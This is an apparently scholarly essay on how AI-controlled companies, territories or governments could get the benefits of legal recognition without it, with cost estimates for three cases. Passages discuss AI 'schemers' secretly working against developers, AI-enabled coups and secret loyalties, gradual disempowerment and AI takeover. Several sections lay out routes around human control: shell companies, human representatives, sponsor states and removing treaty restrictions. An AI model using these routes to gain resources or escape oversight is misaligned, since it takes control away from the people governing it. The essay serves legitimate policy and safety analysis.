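Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could win with trivial losses or had nothing to gain from trade. They expect this to be a long way off. Even an AI better than humans at everything might leave them to maintain its servers so that it could spend its time on more valuable work. Mohseni replies that humans must add more value than the share they need in return, and that rival suppliers will undercut one another. If several countries could each supply an AI-run state with chips, it could play them off against each other unless they negotiated together.

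Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AIs will need humans less as they become more capable. Governments could check whether this is happening in a particular territory by tracking how much it still depends on imported chips, spare parts and foreign technicians. The paper recommends securing long-term commitments early, because a side that is growing stronger has less and less reason to keep its promises.

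Threats also have to be credible. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of an AI that wants zinc owned by humans and can either buy it or steal it. A threat to punish theft is credible only if humans would lose less by carrying it out than by letting the theft go. If the threat is credible, the AI does better by buying, so it will obey the law even if it cares nothing for humans. Treaty partners therefore have reason to prefer penalties that do little harm to the side imposing them, such as stopping the next shipment, over threats of war.

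### Deals with AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want to bargain directly with AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers paying "schemers", AIs that secretly work against their developers, to reveal themselves and help the developers with later, more dangerous models. In *Linkpost*, a summary of the proposal, co-author Buck (2025) concedes that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse. A weaker one might have no better option than to accept.

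*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes what could prevent such deals. Both sides must gain, and each must find the other's promise credible. The AI may fear that people will take back its payment, since it cannot legally own property. Developers may be unable to check whether the AI has kept its word, and they may lack the authority to promise what it wants. A reader commented on the post that governments would strongly disapprove of private companies negotiating with hostile AIs.

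The post therefore favors short deals that both sides can check quickly. A side that receives evidence of past sabotage can check it immediately, which isn't possible with a promise never to seize power. Similarly, before signing the Doha agreement, the United States required the Taliban to reduce violence for a week.

An AI inside a laboratory also has trouble knowing whether an offer is real, because the laboratory controls what the AI sees and could show it a forged contract (Potham 2026, *Making Credible Deals With AI*). Potham suggests mechanisms such as escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the conditions are met, but acknowledges that it is unclear how well these would resist tampering.

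An AI that ran a territory or company would be in a stronger position because it could hire lawyers, check its bank balance and ask several sources whether a treaty existed. It would still have reason to doubt promises that a later government could break, including a promise of future recognition.

The other side would also worry that the AI may behave differently from one task to another, or that its operators may replace it. The organization, rather than the AI, should therefore make the promise, so that the organization stays bound when the model changes. This settles who is responsible for a breach, but it does not ensure that the next model will comply.

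### AI built to obey a state's treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes using AI to make states' own promises more credible. A state would build its AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If two states agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, their agents would refuse orders to carry out such an attack. Each state could then trust the other's agents while monitoring their use less intrusively.

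Under this proposal, the state makes the promise and is responsible if its agent breaks it. The agent is not a party to the treaty, and the article describes giving it legal personality as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. Recognition is therefore relevant only to the state. An AI-controlled entity is different because the AI itself decides whether the entity will keep its promise.

The article acknowledges unsolved technical, legal and political problems. An agent would have to interpret vague treaty language, so the article considers having it apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or sending disputes to a special tribunal. States would also need to verify that the agents in use were the ones they had inspected. Even then, a government could give a forbidden task to people or to an agent without the restriction. The article also does not cover agents that private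 companies deploy, so its proposal would not restrain an AI-run company.

The proposal would be hardest to apply to an existing state that an AI already controlled. That state could sign the treaty and install compliant agents throughout its ministries, but the AI in charge might be able to remove the restrictions later. The state's partners would need a check that the AI could not disable, such as control over the supply of replacement chips or inspectors with access to the state's data centers.

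## Routes by which an AI could obtain the same benefits without recognition

Most of the substitutes described so far provide one benefit each. An AI could obtain several at once by working through a person or institution that already has legal status, such as a company, a human representative, a friendly state or a government in office.

| Route | What it can supply | What it cannot supply | Who can close it |
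|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Property, contracts, bank accounts, lawsuits | Immunity, treaties, membership of the IMF | The place that registered it, and the countries where it does business |
| Human representatives | Signatures, and property in their own names | Rights that the AI could enforce against them | The representatives themselves, and prosecutors |
| Sponsor state | A flag for ships, satellite filings, use of its treaties | Acceptance by other states | The sponsor, and the states on which it depends |
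| Control of a recognized government | Nearly everything a state has | Protection from sanctions or from a recognized rival | Institutions at home, and other governments |

### Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed the best-known version of the company route in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He observed that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank. The software would still need a legal form, and Bayern suggested the American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a legal person, separate from its owners, who are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern argues that this contract can commit the company to follow a program's decisions, and that the last human member can then leave.

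Whether an LLC can continue to exist without members depends on state law. More than twenty states base their statutes on a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the operating agreement can change this default. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement provides.

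Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, thinks courts would refuse to let such a company continue. He argues that even if the wording of the statutes permits it, the result would defeat their intent and structure. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible* (2019) that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole too. Judges would also struggle to distinguish a company run by software from an ordinary business that follows automatic procedures. It is also unclear who would bring the case, since someone who sold the company a house and received the full price would have little reason to sue.

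Scherer may be right about a company with no members, but that matters little because a company with one member who never interferes is plainly lawful and, as Bayern notes, would behave in much the same way. The difference is that the member could step in, or a court could order them to.

Delaware requires the directors of its corporations to be human, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. LLCs, by contrast, do not need directors. Reyes (2021) describes several states that changed their business law to accommodate companies run entirely by code. Vermont, for example, lets one type of LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology.

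A company is very useful to an AI because an AI can own nothing itself. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, find that the law treats AI systems as objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that ownership rules depend on tracing property to an owner, and that the law can reassign abandoned property when nobody can trace it. Money held by a program with no owner might therefore go to someone else. Holding the money in a company gives it a legal owner.

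The company could also make contracts, sue in its own name and hold a bank account if it passed the bank's checks. In the United States it might spend money on political campaigns, which federal law bars foreign governments from doing. But it would have no sovereign immunity, and it could not make a treaty or join the IMF.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that companies controlled by software would have their greatest advantage in crime, because software is hard to catch, impossible to imprison and unafraid of death. A company would give the software an identity it could use to trade while hiding that it was software.

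LoPucki doubts that any government could prevent this. American states compete to register companies, which discourages them from imposing strict rules. A company can also avoid one state's rules by moving its registration elsewhere. And governments, especially in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register. In 2021 Congress required most small companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

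Detection is difficult, but LoPucki goes too far in calling regulation "virtually impossible". A company can change its registration more easily than it can move its data centers, customers and staff, and the countries where it does business can set their own conditions wherever it is registered. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires many AI providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they sell there. A country could also require every large company to name a person who answers for its decisions. Officials would then have someone to question and prosecute, though they might still not know whether that person was taking instructions from an AI.

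The legislature where the company is registered can change the law, and Bayern acknowledges that the state could seek to dissolve a particular company.

### Laws that deny AI legal personality

Some American states have passed laws against legal personality for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, animals or the weather. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

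The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such measures. It lists North Dakota's as enacted, but Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) notes that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a ban 94 to 2 in March 2026. It apparently did not become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on technology in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

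These laws would do little to stop an AI-run company (kind A) because, as Liebman observes, the Idaho and Utah statutes do not affect the legal personality of corporations. Another legal scholar, Linda Halsey, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personality because the ban conflicts with the personality of companies that operate through AI. A court could avoid the conflict by treating the company as the person and the AI as its equipment.

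The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by voiding any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager of a company and preventing AI systems from owning property. Anything an AI managed would belong to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. But the bill defines "person" to include companies, so an AI-run company that operated its own AI could be the responsible person and keep the assets. The bill also does not address a human manager who approves everything an AI recommends.

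The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was still pending in June. The Regulatory Review criticizes these laws because none of them expires or requires legislators to look at the science again. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding has changed. Either would keep the ban in force for now. But a ban on legal personality for AI does not regulate who controls a company, so legislators would need separate rules to deal with AI-run companies.

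### If one country granted personality

A country could also make the AI itself a legal person, and Chesterman thinks other states would then probably recognize its status.

Courts usually decide whether an organization exists by looking to the law of the place where it was formed. In *Bumper Development v. Commissioner of Police* (1991), a ruined Hindu temple claimed a bronze statue that had ended up in London. The English Court of Appeal allowed the claim because the temple was a legal person under Indian law, even though English law would not have treated it as one. An AI with legal personality under another country's law could make the same argument.

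This route would not work everywhere. Utah's government bodies would have to refuse to recognize the AI as a legal person, and courts elsewhere could decide that doing so would offend their own public policy. Other countries might also not apply a breakaway territory's laws. Britain's Foreign Corporations Act might help if the territory made its AI a corporate body, but no British court has considered the question.

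Chesterman argues that every state should refrain from granting AI systems legal personality for now, because developers could use the new "person" to escape blame. Chesterman's options for states include restricting legal personality to humans and their institutions, making it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines, and letting AI systems act for humans in limited areas such as trading, without rights of their own. Another option is an international charter to coordinate standards, so that no single jurisdiction could upset the system. Only the charter deals directly with a country that grants personality to attract business, and that country would have the least reason to sign it.

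### Human representatives

An AI without legal personality can still benefit from property that a person holds for it. The person can sign a lease, own shares or hire a lawyer, and use them as the AI asks. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Since the chatbot could not legally own anything, its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money.

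This arrangement is weak because the AI has no legal claim on its representative. An agent acts for a principal, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of agency law, says that a computer program cannot be either one. If someone holding $1 million for an AI kept the money, the AI could not sue. An ordinary trust would not solve the problem, because it needs a beneficiary who can enforce it. Some places allow trusts for a purpose instead, but another human usually has to enforce them.

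A representative who holds property for an AI can lose it even if they are loyal. Their creditors may take it, a divorcing spouse may claim a share, and their heirs may inherit it. A company avoids these risks because it owns the property itself. It can also sue a dishonest manager, but it needs someone willing to hire the lawyers and appear in court.

The representatives also take on risks. British law requires company directors to exercise independent judgment, so a director who signed whatever an AI proposed could be breaching that duty. Someone whose instructions the directors habitually follow can count as a "shadow director" and share some of their responsibilities. An AI could not, because only a person can be a shadow director, so the human directors would answer for the decisions alone. Representative Claggett, the sponsor of the Ohio bill, wants courts to hold humans responsible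 more generally, and told News From The States that the law should blame the human and "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

Representatives can also speak for an AI-run territory abroad, but this doesn't give them diplomatic status. In the United States, they may have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign principals to disclose it. This requirement could apply even if the United States didn't recognize the territory, because the Act's definition of a foreign government includes insurgents who claim to govern, whether or not they are recognized.

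A government can reach an AI-controlled entity most easily through its human representatives. It can arrest them, use sanctions to make their work illegal, or offer them immunity from prosecution in return for evidence. The AI could recruit replacements, but each would learn something about how the entity worked and could later tell investigators. Representatives can also stop cooperating, which limits what the AI can do as long as it needs them.

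### A sponsor state

A recognized state can do things for an AI-controlled entity that no company or individual can. It can register the entity's ships, make the international filings for its satellites, and host its servers under a data embassy agreement like Estonia's with Luxembourg. It can also recognize a breakaway territory and make treaties with it.

A small state may do this for money. In December 2009 Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 10,000 people, recognized Abkhazia, a region that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Nauru had asked Russia for $50 million in aid. An entity that could afford a large AI data center could probably afford a similar payment.

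An AI-controlled entity that paid a state for recognition would not get much for the money. Nauru was only the fourth UN member to recognize Abkhazia, and its support did not bring Abkhazia a seat at the United Nations or normal access to Western banks. Such support can also be short-lived. Vanuatu and Tuvalu, two other Pacific states, recognized Abkhazia in 2011, but both had reversed their positions by 2014 and established relations with Georgia.

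A sponsoring country's existing treaties may be more useful to an AI-controlled entity than its recognition. Many countries have signed investment treaties that let a company from one country bring an arbitration claim directly against the other's government, for example if it seizes the company's property. Some of these treaties determine a company's nationality solely by where it was incorporated. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), a majority of the arbitrators accepted a company as Lithuanian even though Ukrainians owned 99 percent of it. An AI-run company registered in the right country could use such a treaty to seek compensation if a foreign government seized its servers, and the tribunal might not examine who made the company's decisions. Governments can prevent this by writing treaties that exclude companies with no real business in the country where they are registered.

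Ship registration works similarly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, but many owners choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands with little other connection to them. A company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a weak link does not entitle other states to challenge a ship's registration.

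An AI-run company could register its ships under a country's flag, as other shipowners do. The flag would protect the ships from much interference on the high seas, but it would also place them under that country's authority. Panama used this authority in 2019 to remove about 60 ships linked to Iran and Syria from its registry.

### Floating data centers

Some people imagine that an AI could do without a sponsor by moving to the high seas. In October 2023 a supposed company called Del Complex announced a fleet of barges for training AI, each of which would be a sovereign state outside American and European regulation. Vice traced the project to an artist, Sterling Crispin, who answered its questions in character. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", according to Data Center Dynamics.

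The barges were fictional, but McDonough Monroy, a researcher in maritime law at Ghent University, took the announcement at face value, and the legal analysis is still useful. If such a barge can navigate, it is probably a ship and comes under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, or is stateless if it has no flag. If it is an artificial island, it comes under the jurisdiction of the state responsible for putting it there. A state cannot be founded on a ship or an artificial island because neither counts as territory, and the law of the sea bars claims of sovereignty over the high seas.

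A company called HavenCo tried this on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast that a British family occupied in the 1960s and declared independent. A German court held in 1978 that Sealand was not a state, and no country has recognized it. In 2000 HavenCo began offering to host data there, beyond the reach of other countries' laws. It attracted few customers and fell out with Sealand's ruling family, which took over the business, and it went offline in 2008. HavenCo had also depended on suppliers and network connections in countries whose laws it was supposed to escape, and an AI on a barge would likewise need fuel, spare parts and a data link.

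Other governments can often close this route by putting pressure on the sponsor. Nauru once licensed hundreds of offshore banks, many with no real office. In 2002 the US Treasury named the country a money-laundering concern, which threatened its access to American banks. Nauru later abolished the offshore banks. Pressure would be much less effective against a larger sponsor, such as Turkey, which backs northern Cyprus.

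### Control of a government that is already recognized

An AI that controlled the government of an existing state (kind C) would not have to ask for most of these benefits. Recognition belongs to the state, and whoever other countries accept as its government usually keeps the state's accounts, seats and immunities. The Kelantan case suggests that English courts would not ask who controlled the state's ministers.

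*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes one way such a government could come to power. It argues that people who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could do the same work without refusing. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that the government or army later adopts. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

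Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on people who use AI to take power. If a president seized power with obedient AI systems and went on making the decisions, the government would be a human dictatorship, not an AI-controlled entity. It would be AI-controlled if the president came to depend on the systems so heavily that they made the decisions, or if the systems had their own goals all along. Other countries might see the same president in public in each case.

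*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower path that needs no coup. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes, labor and military service, which gives officials a reason to listen to them. If AI supplied most of these, officials could rely on it for more and more decisions while citizens lost the means to object. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the change of government might have no clear date.

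Other countries have so far shown little concern about governments that give AI an official role. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a human still answered for its work. The European Union opened a further round of membership talks with Albania that November. This suggests that an AI with a government title would not cause alarm by itself, but it is little evidence of how governments would react to an AI that ran a country.

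### What would lead other states to withdraw acceptance

An open seizure of power would be the most likely trigger. The African Union suspends members after an unconstitutional change of government, as it did with Niger in 2023. Its rules cover military coups and leaders who refuse to leave office after losing an election. Suspension bars a government from the organization's meetings but does not end other states' recognition of it. American law cuts off many kinds of aid when a coup removes an elected leader, but only if the military plays a decisive part. An AI-enabled coup that relied on police drones or control of computer networks might fall outside that law.

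If the AI had gained control gradually, other governments would first need evidence of who held power. A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton gathered such evidence about Manchukuo, the state Japan set up in northeastern China in 1932. It found that the ministers were Chinese but that Japanese officials held most of the real power, and League members then agreed not to recognize Manchukuo. But Manchukuo was a new state that a foreign army had created, so the decision is a closer precedent for a breakaway territory than for an existing state.

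A similar inquiry into an AI's influence could ask whether ministers had ever rejected its advice on something important, and whether they could switch it off and keep governing. The answers might be unclear, because a minister who always agrees with the AI may be under its control or may simply find its advice good. The government could also refuse to let investigators in.

Even with good evidence, withdrawing recognition would make it harder for other countries to protect their citizens and companies there. They might also have no rival authority to turn to, whereas Britain had one in Libya. Accepting a rival may also achieve little. Britain and many other countries accepted an opposition coalition as the legitimate representative of the Syrian people in 2012, but Bashar al-Assad's government still controlled Damascus and kept Syria's seat at the United Nations.

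Governments would therefore be more likely to react to what an AI-controlled state did than to the fact that an AI controlled it. They might recognize a rival government or impose sanctions if the state attacked a neighbor or killed its own people. But many would probably keep dealing with it if it paid its debts and kept its treaties, and those dealings could be enough to preserve its access to the IMF.

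People inside the country are better placed to close this route, if they act before the AI has control. Legislators can require a named official to make certain decisions and give reasons for them, and courts and auditors can check whether that happens. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that independent experts test AI systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI from several suppliers so that no single company's systems run the whole state.

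## Three worked cases: what each AI-controlled entity would need

This section works through one example of each kind of AI-controlled entity, labelled Case A, B or C to match its kind. The calculations separate what non-recognition denies the entity from what the entity would pay for substitutes. Nobody has measured these costs for an AI-controlled entity, so several inputs are guesses. Each guess is marked "assume" or "assumed", and readers can replace it with their own number.

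### Case A: an enterprise earning $2 billion a year

Assume that the $2 billion is revenue and that the enterprise rents out computing from servers spread evenly over six countries. It loses none of that revenue to non-recognition, because it has no land or people, so no foreign ministry could recognize it as a state. Immunity would do little for it. Even a state could lose servers like these to a creditor, because courts treat property that a state rents to customers as commercial.

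The enterprise does need to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that these three rights matter most for peaceful trade between humans and AIs, and they note that corporations already have them. The enterprise can therefore get them by forming companies:

- Six companies at an assumed $1 million each a year for directors, accounts and local lawyers: $6 million
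- A central legal and compliance team, assumed: $14 million
- Total: $20 million, or 1 percent of revenue

The enterprise would pay more to protect itself against a government seizing its servers. Assume the servers cost $600 million a year to run and replace. To keep serving every customer after losing one of its six countries, the enterprise needs 6/5 of its normal capacity, so that the other five can carry the whole load. The extra fifth costs $120 million a year, or 6 percent of revenue. Spreading the servers over ten countries would cut this to about $67 million. But a recognized state in the same business would face much the same risk, so the spare capacity is not a cost of non-recognition.

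### Case B: a territory of one million people

The base figures for Case B come from Northern Cyprus, because only Turkey recognizes it and it imports most of what it consumes. According to the World Bank's *Beyond Bottlenecks* (2025), it imported $2.8 billion of goods in 2023 and exported only $159.5 million. Tourism, universities and other services earned a surplus of $2.4 billion, which paid for most of the difference.

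The same report puts the local government's own revenue at about €1.3 billion, or 25 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of €5.2 billion (about $5.6 billion at 2023 exchange rates). Yalın (2025) gives a similar figure of about $5 billion in a newspaper column. Goods imports therefore equal about half of GDP.

To scale this up to a million people, I assume an income per head of $14,599, from Cyprus FAQ's *GDP of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus Reaches 3.6 Billion Euros*. The source is a small news site, but the figure is roughly consistent with the other data. Dividing $5.6 billion by it gives about 384,000 people, and the TRNC Central Bank (2026) reports 189,791 people employed in late 2025. If the figure is wrong, most of the dollar amounts below would change, but their shares of income would stay nearly the same.

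The territory in Case B then has a yearly income of $14.6 billion, goods imports of $7.3 billion and goods exports of about $415 million. We assume it also buys $1 billion of AI chips a year, which Northern Cyprus does not.

| Yearly cost of non-recognition | Assumption | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied: cheap IMF finance | A quota like Kosovo's, with money 5 percentage points cheaper than on the market | 9 | 15 |
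| Denied: goods exports | Recognition would add nothing, or would double exports and leave 30 percent of the extra sales as local income | 0 | 125 |
| Substitutes: dearer imports | Non-recognition explains none of the price gap described below, or a quarter of its highest estimate | 0 | 330 |
| Substitutes: payments through extra banks | Fees of 0.5 or 2 percent of goods imports | 37 | 146 |
| Substitutes: chips through a middleman | A markup of 5 or 20 percent | 50 | 200 |
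| Substitutes: stocks of food and fuel | Three or six months' supply of goods that make up 35 percent of imports, at a yearly cost of 10 percent of their value | 64 | 128 |
| Total | | 160 | 944 |

Because it is unrecognized, the territory misses out on $9 million to $140 million a year, at most 1 percent of its income. Substitutes cost it another $150 million to $800 million, or 1 to 5.5 percent.

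The IMF figure is small because the loans are small. With a quota the size of Kosovo's, the territory could borrow about $177 million if it were allowed the same multiple of its quota that Kosovo borrowed in 2010. Paying 5 percentage points less interest on that loan would save about $9 million a year. The high estimate adds the saving on a new SDR allocation as large as the one Kosovo received in 2021.

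The figure for higher import prices is the least certain. The World Bank compared what Northern Cyprus and similar economies paid for the same product from the same country, and found that Northern Cyprus paid 10 to 22 percent more. Across all $7.3 billion of imports, that gap would cost between $660 million and $1.3 billion. But the World Bank links the gap strongly to import licenses and permits that the local authorities require, so the table includes no more than a quarter of it as a cost of non-recognition.

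These yearly averages don't reflect the much larger risk of depending on one trading partner. Turkey supplied 70 percent of Northern Cyprus's imports in 2023 and bought nearly 80 percent of its exports. In 2025 the territory bought about $23 of Turkish goods for every $1 it sold to Turkey, according to trade figures in Cyprus FAQ (2026). If the AI-run territory depended as heavily on one sponsor and that sponsor stopped trading with it, the territory would lose $5.1 billion of imports, equal to more than a third of its yearly income.

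The sponsor might also pay much of the cost. Outside grants to Northern Cyprus reached 5 percent of GDP in 2024. At that rate, the territory in Case B would receive $730 million a year, close to the highest cost estimate for its substitutes. Accepting the money would give the sponsor another way to put pressure on the AI.

### Case C: a state with $12 billion out of reach

Case C is a hypothetical state with a yearly income of $100 billion, $7 billion of reserves abroad and $5 billion at the IMF. The last two figures are close to real ones. Afghanistan had about $7 billion in the United States when the Taliban took Kabul, and Venezuela had about $4.9 billion at the IMF when the Fund resumed dealings with it. The state loses nothing as long as other governments accept its government. If they all stopped at once, it would lose the use of $12 billion, or 12 percent of a year's income.

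A state that loses access to its money can still own it and earn returns on it, so it loses less than if the money were taken. The Afghan Fund (2026), the Swiss foundation that received half of the Afghan reserves held in the United States, reported that its assets grew from $3.94 billion to $4.11 billion during 2025, or about 4.3 percent. The half still in New York also remains the property of the Afghan state, as the Open Society Justice Initiative (2025) emphasized after the appeals court's ruling.

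Suppose the government in Case C borrowed $12 billion to replace what it could not reach, at an assumed interest rate of 10 percent:

- Reserves: it pays 10 percent while its own money earns 4.3 percent, so the net cost is 5.7 percent of $7 billion, or about $400 million a year.
- IMF money: assume that it is all SDRs, which would have cost 2.9 percent to use. The extra cost is 7.1 percent of $5 billion, or about $350 million a year.
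- Total: about $750 million a year, or 0.75 percent of income.

At 20 percent interest, the cost would be nearly $2 billion. For a country with an income of $20 billion, roughly Afghanistan's before the Taliban returned, even the cheaper loan would cost almost 4 percent of income each year.

An unrecognized government might not find a lender at any interest rate, because a later government could refuse to repay. It would then have to cut imports or save up new reserves, probably during a crisis. Its people would also go without what the money could have bought. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that at least 69 countries used their 2021 SDRs to help fund their budgets, while Venezuela could not use its own. The calculation leaves out emergency loans from the IMF, which turned down Nicolás Maduro's request for pandemic finance in March 2020, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela presses IMF to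 unfreeze $5bn in assets*.

Some substitutes would come from outsiders who wanted to help the population. After the Taliban took over, the US government licensed humanitarian aid and the World Bank approved more than $1 billion for Afghanistan, according to *Da Afghanistan Bank's Foreign Exchange Reserves*. The World Bank also worked with the UN on a way to swap aid dollars for Afghan currency. Donors controlled that money, so an AI in charge of the ministries could not have redirected it to buy chips.

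Two things could change the total a lot. If foreign governments recognized a rival, the rival might spend the reserves, and the state could permanently lose all $7 billion. If the government expected trouble and brought home an assumed $500 million a month, only $1 billion would remain abroad after a year.

### Which benefits matter to which entity

In the table below, "needed" means the entity depends on the benefit and has no adequate substitute. "Useful" means it would gain from the benefit but can manage without it. "Replaceable at a cost" means it needs the function but can get it another way, and "irrelevant" means the benefit would do nothing for it.

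| Benefit | Case A: enterprise | Case B: territory | Case C: existing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from lawsuits and seizure | Irrelevant | Useful | Needed |
| Immunity for officials | Irrelevant | Useful | Useful |
| Suing in foreign courts | Replaceable at a cost | Replaceable at a cost | Needed |
| Having its laws given effect abroad | Irrelevant | Replaceable at a cost | Replaceable at a cost |
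| Control of state assets abroad | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Needed |
| Official account at a central bank | Irrelevant | Replaceable at a cost | Replaceable at a cost |
| IMF membership | Irrelevant | Useful | Replaceable at a cost |
| Satellite filings | Replaceable at a cost | Replaceable at a cost | Replaceable at a cost |
| Making treaties | Replaceable at a cost | Useful | Useful |

All three "needed" verdicts are in Case C because its entity is the only one that starts with a state's property. A company can sue on behalf of the enterprise or the territory, but it cannot stand in for a state trying to recover its own reserves. If other governments recognize a rival, only the rival can claim those reserves.

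The state in Case C needs immunity because creditors could otherwise take its reserves. But this immunity belongs to the state, so foreign governments could not use it as leverage just by refusing to recognize the AI's ministers.

IMF membership is rated "useful" rather than "needed" for the territory because it has never had IMF money and has built its budget without it. The state in Case C has $5 billion at the IMF and may be counting on it, but it could replace that sum by borrowing or by drawing on its $7 billion of other reserves. If it could neither borrow nor reach those reserves, IMF membership would be rated "needed".

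Treaties are "replaceable" for the enterprise because it can form a company in a country whose investment treaties protect its companies' property abroad. The territory and the state want treaties for matters that no company can handle, such as borders and air traffic, though informal agreements could cover some of these.

### If the AI could overpower states

The verdicts assume an AI that cannot take what it wants by force. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. People can reliably control low-power systems. Moderate-power systems are roughly as capable as humans and might win or lose a conflict with them, while high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. Recognition matters little for a low-power system, because whoever controls its computers can switch it off.

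Recognition might not matter at all for the strongest AI systems. Salib and Goldstein write that such systems "may simply not need anything from humans". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, goes further in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues against the hope that trade would protect people because of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

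In one of Yudkowsky's examples of the principle, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia specializes in buns and trades some for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes both sides continue to exist and keep their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their feed. Similarly, a superintelligence might get more from the sunlight falling on Earth than people could pay for it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that if people turned out to be more productive, an AI that strong could probably force them to work instead of paying them.

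This argument assumes that the AI always wants more resources, that it gives up less by taking them than by buying them, and that it can keep its own hardware running after attacking the people who make that hardware. Yudkowsky defends the first assumption by arguing that companies make more money from AIs that work relentlessly on hard problems, so if one company built an easygoing AI, it or a competitor would then build a more driven one.

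### If even a very capable AI still needs people

According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing, since it could then be profitable to starve people and use their energy for AI.

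The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee to a rival AI, and the AI does not care about the future. If people can flee, an AI that takes too much from them loses them to a competitor. If they are trapped, a patient AI takes only part of what they produce, so that they keep producing. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so the AI does better by paying them in advance.

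Thompson's argument supports the value of recognition less than it may seem to. An AI that taxes a captive population has a reason to keep people alive, but it would need a foreign court or an IMF quota only to deal with people it could not control.

Salib and Goldstein also think that people could stay useful to AIs for a long time. They add that even if human labor became worthless, an AI might trade for people's land and materials. But that trade would last only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

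In Mohseni's model, whether trade alone can benefit both parties depends on how much the AI would lose by working without people, not on how capable it is. So the two sides disagree mainly about when, if ever, AI will be able to run and replace its own hardware without people.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls this stage "self-sufficient AI". At that point, if every person died, AI systems could still run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on and keep making more copies of themselves. In January 2026 Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 percent, with a median estimate of 50 years, in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

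Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or last long enough between repairs. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in the heads of its workers. Cotra expects companies to train AI on those jobs because automating them would be so profitable, and expects smarter systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because so many small jobs in so many places still need a person.

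In Case B, if Cotra is right, a territory of one million people could have more than enough workers to support its own chip industry, provided it had the robots and raw materials. If Lee is right, it would have to keep buying hardware from abroad, and non-recognition would keep raising the price.

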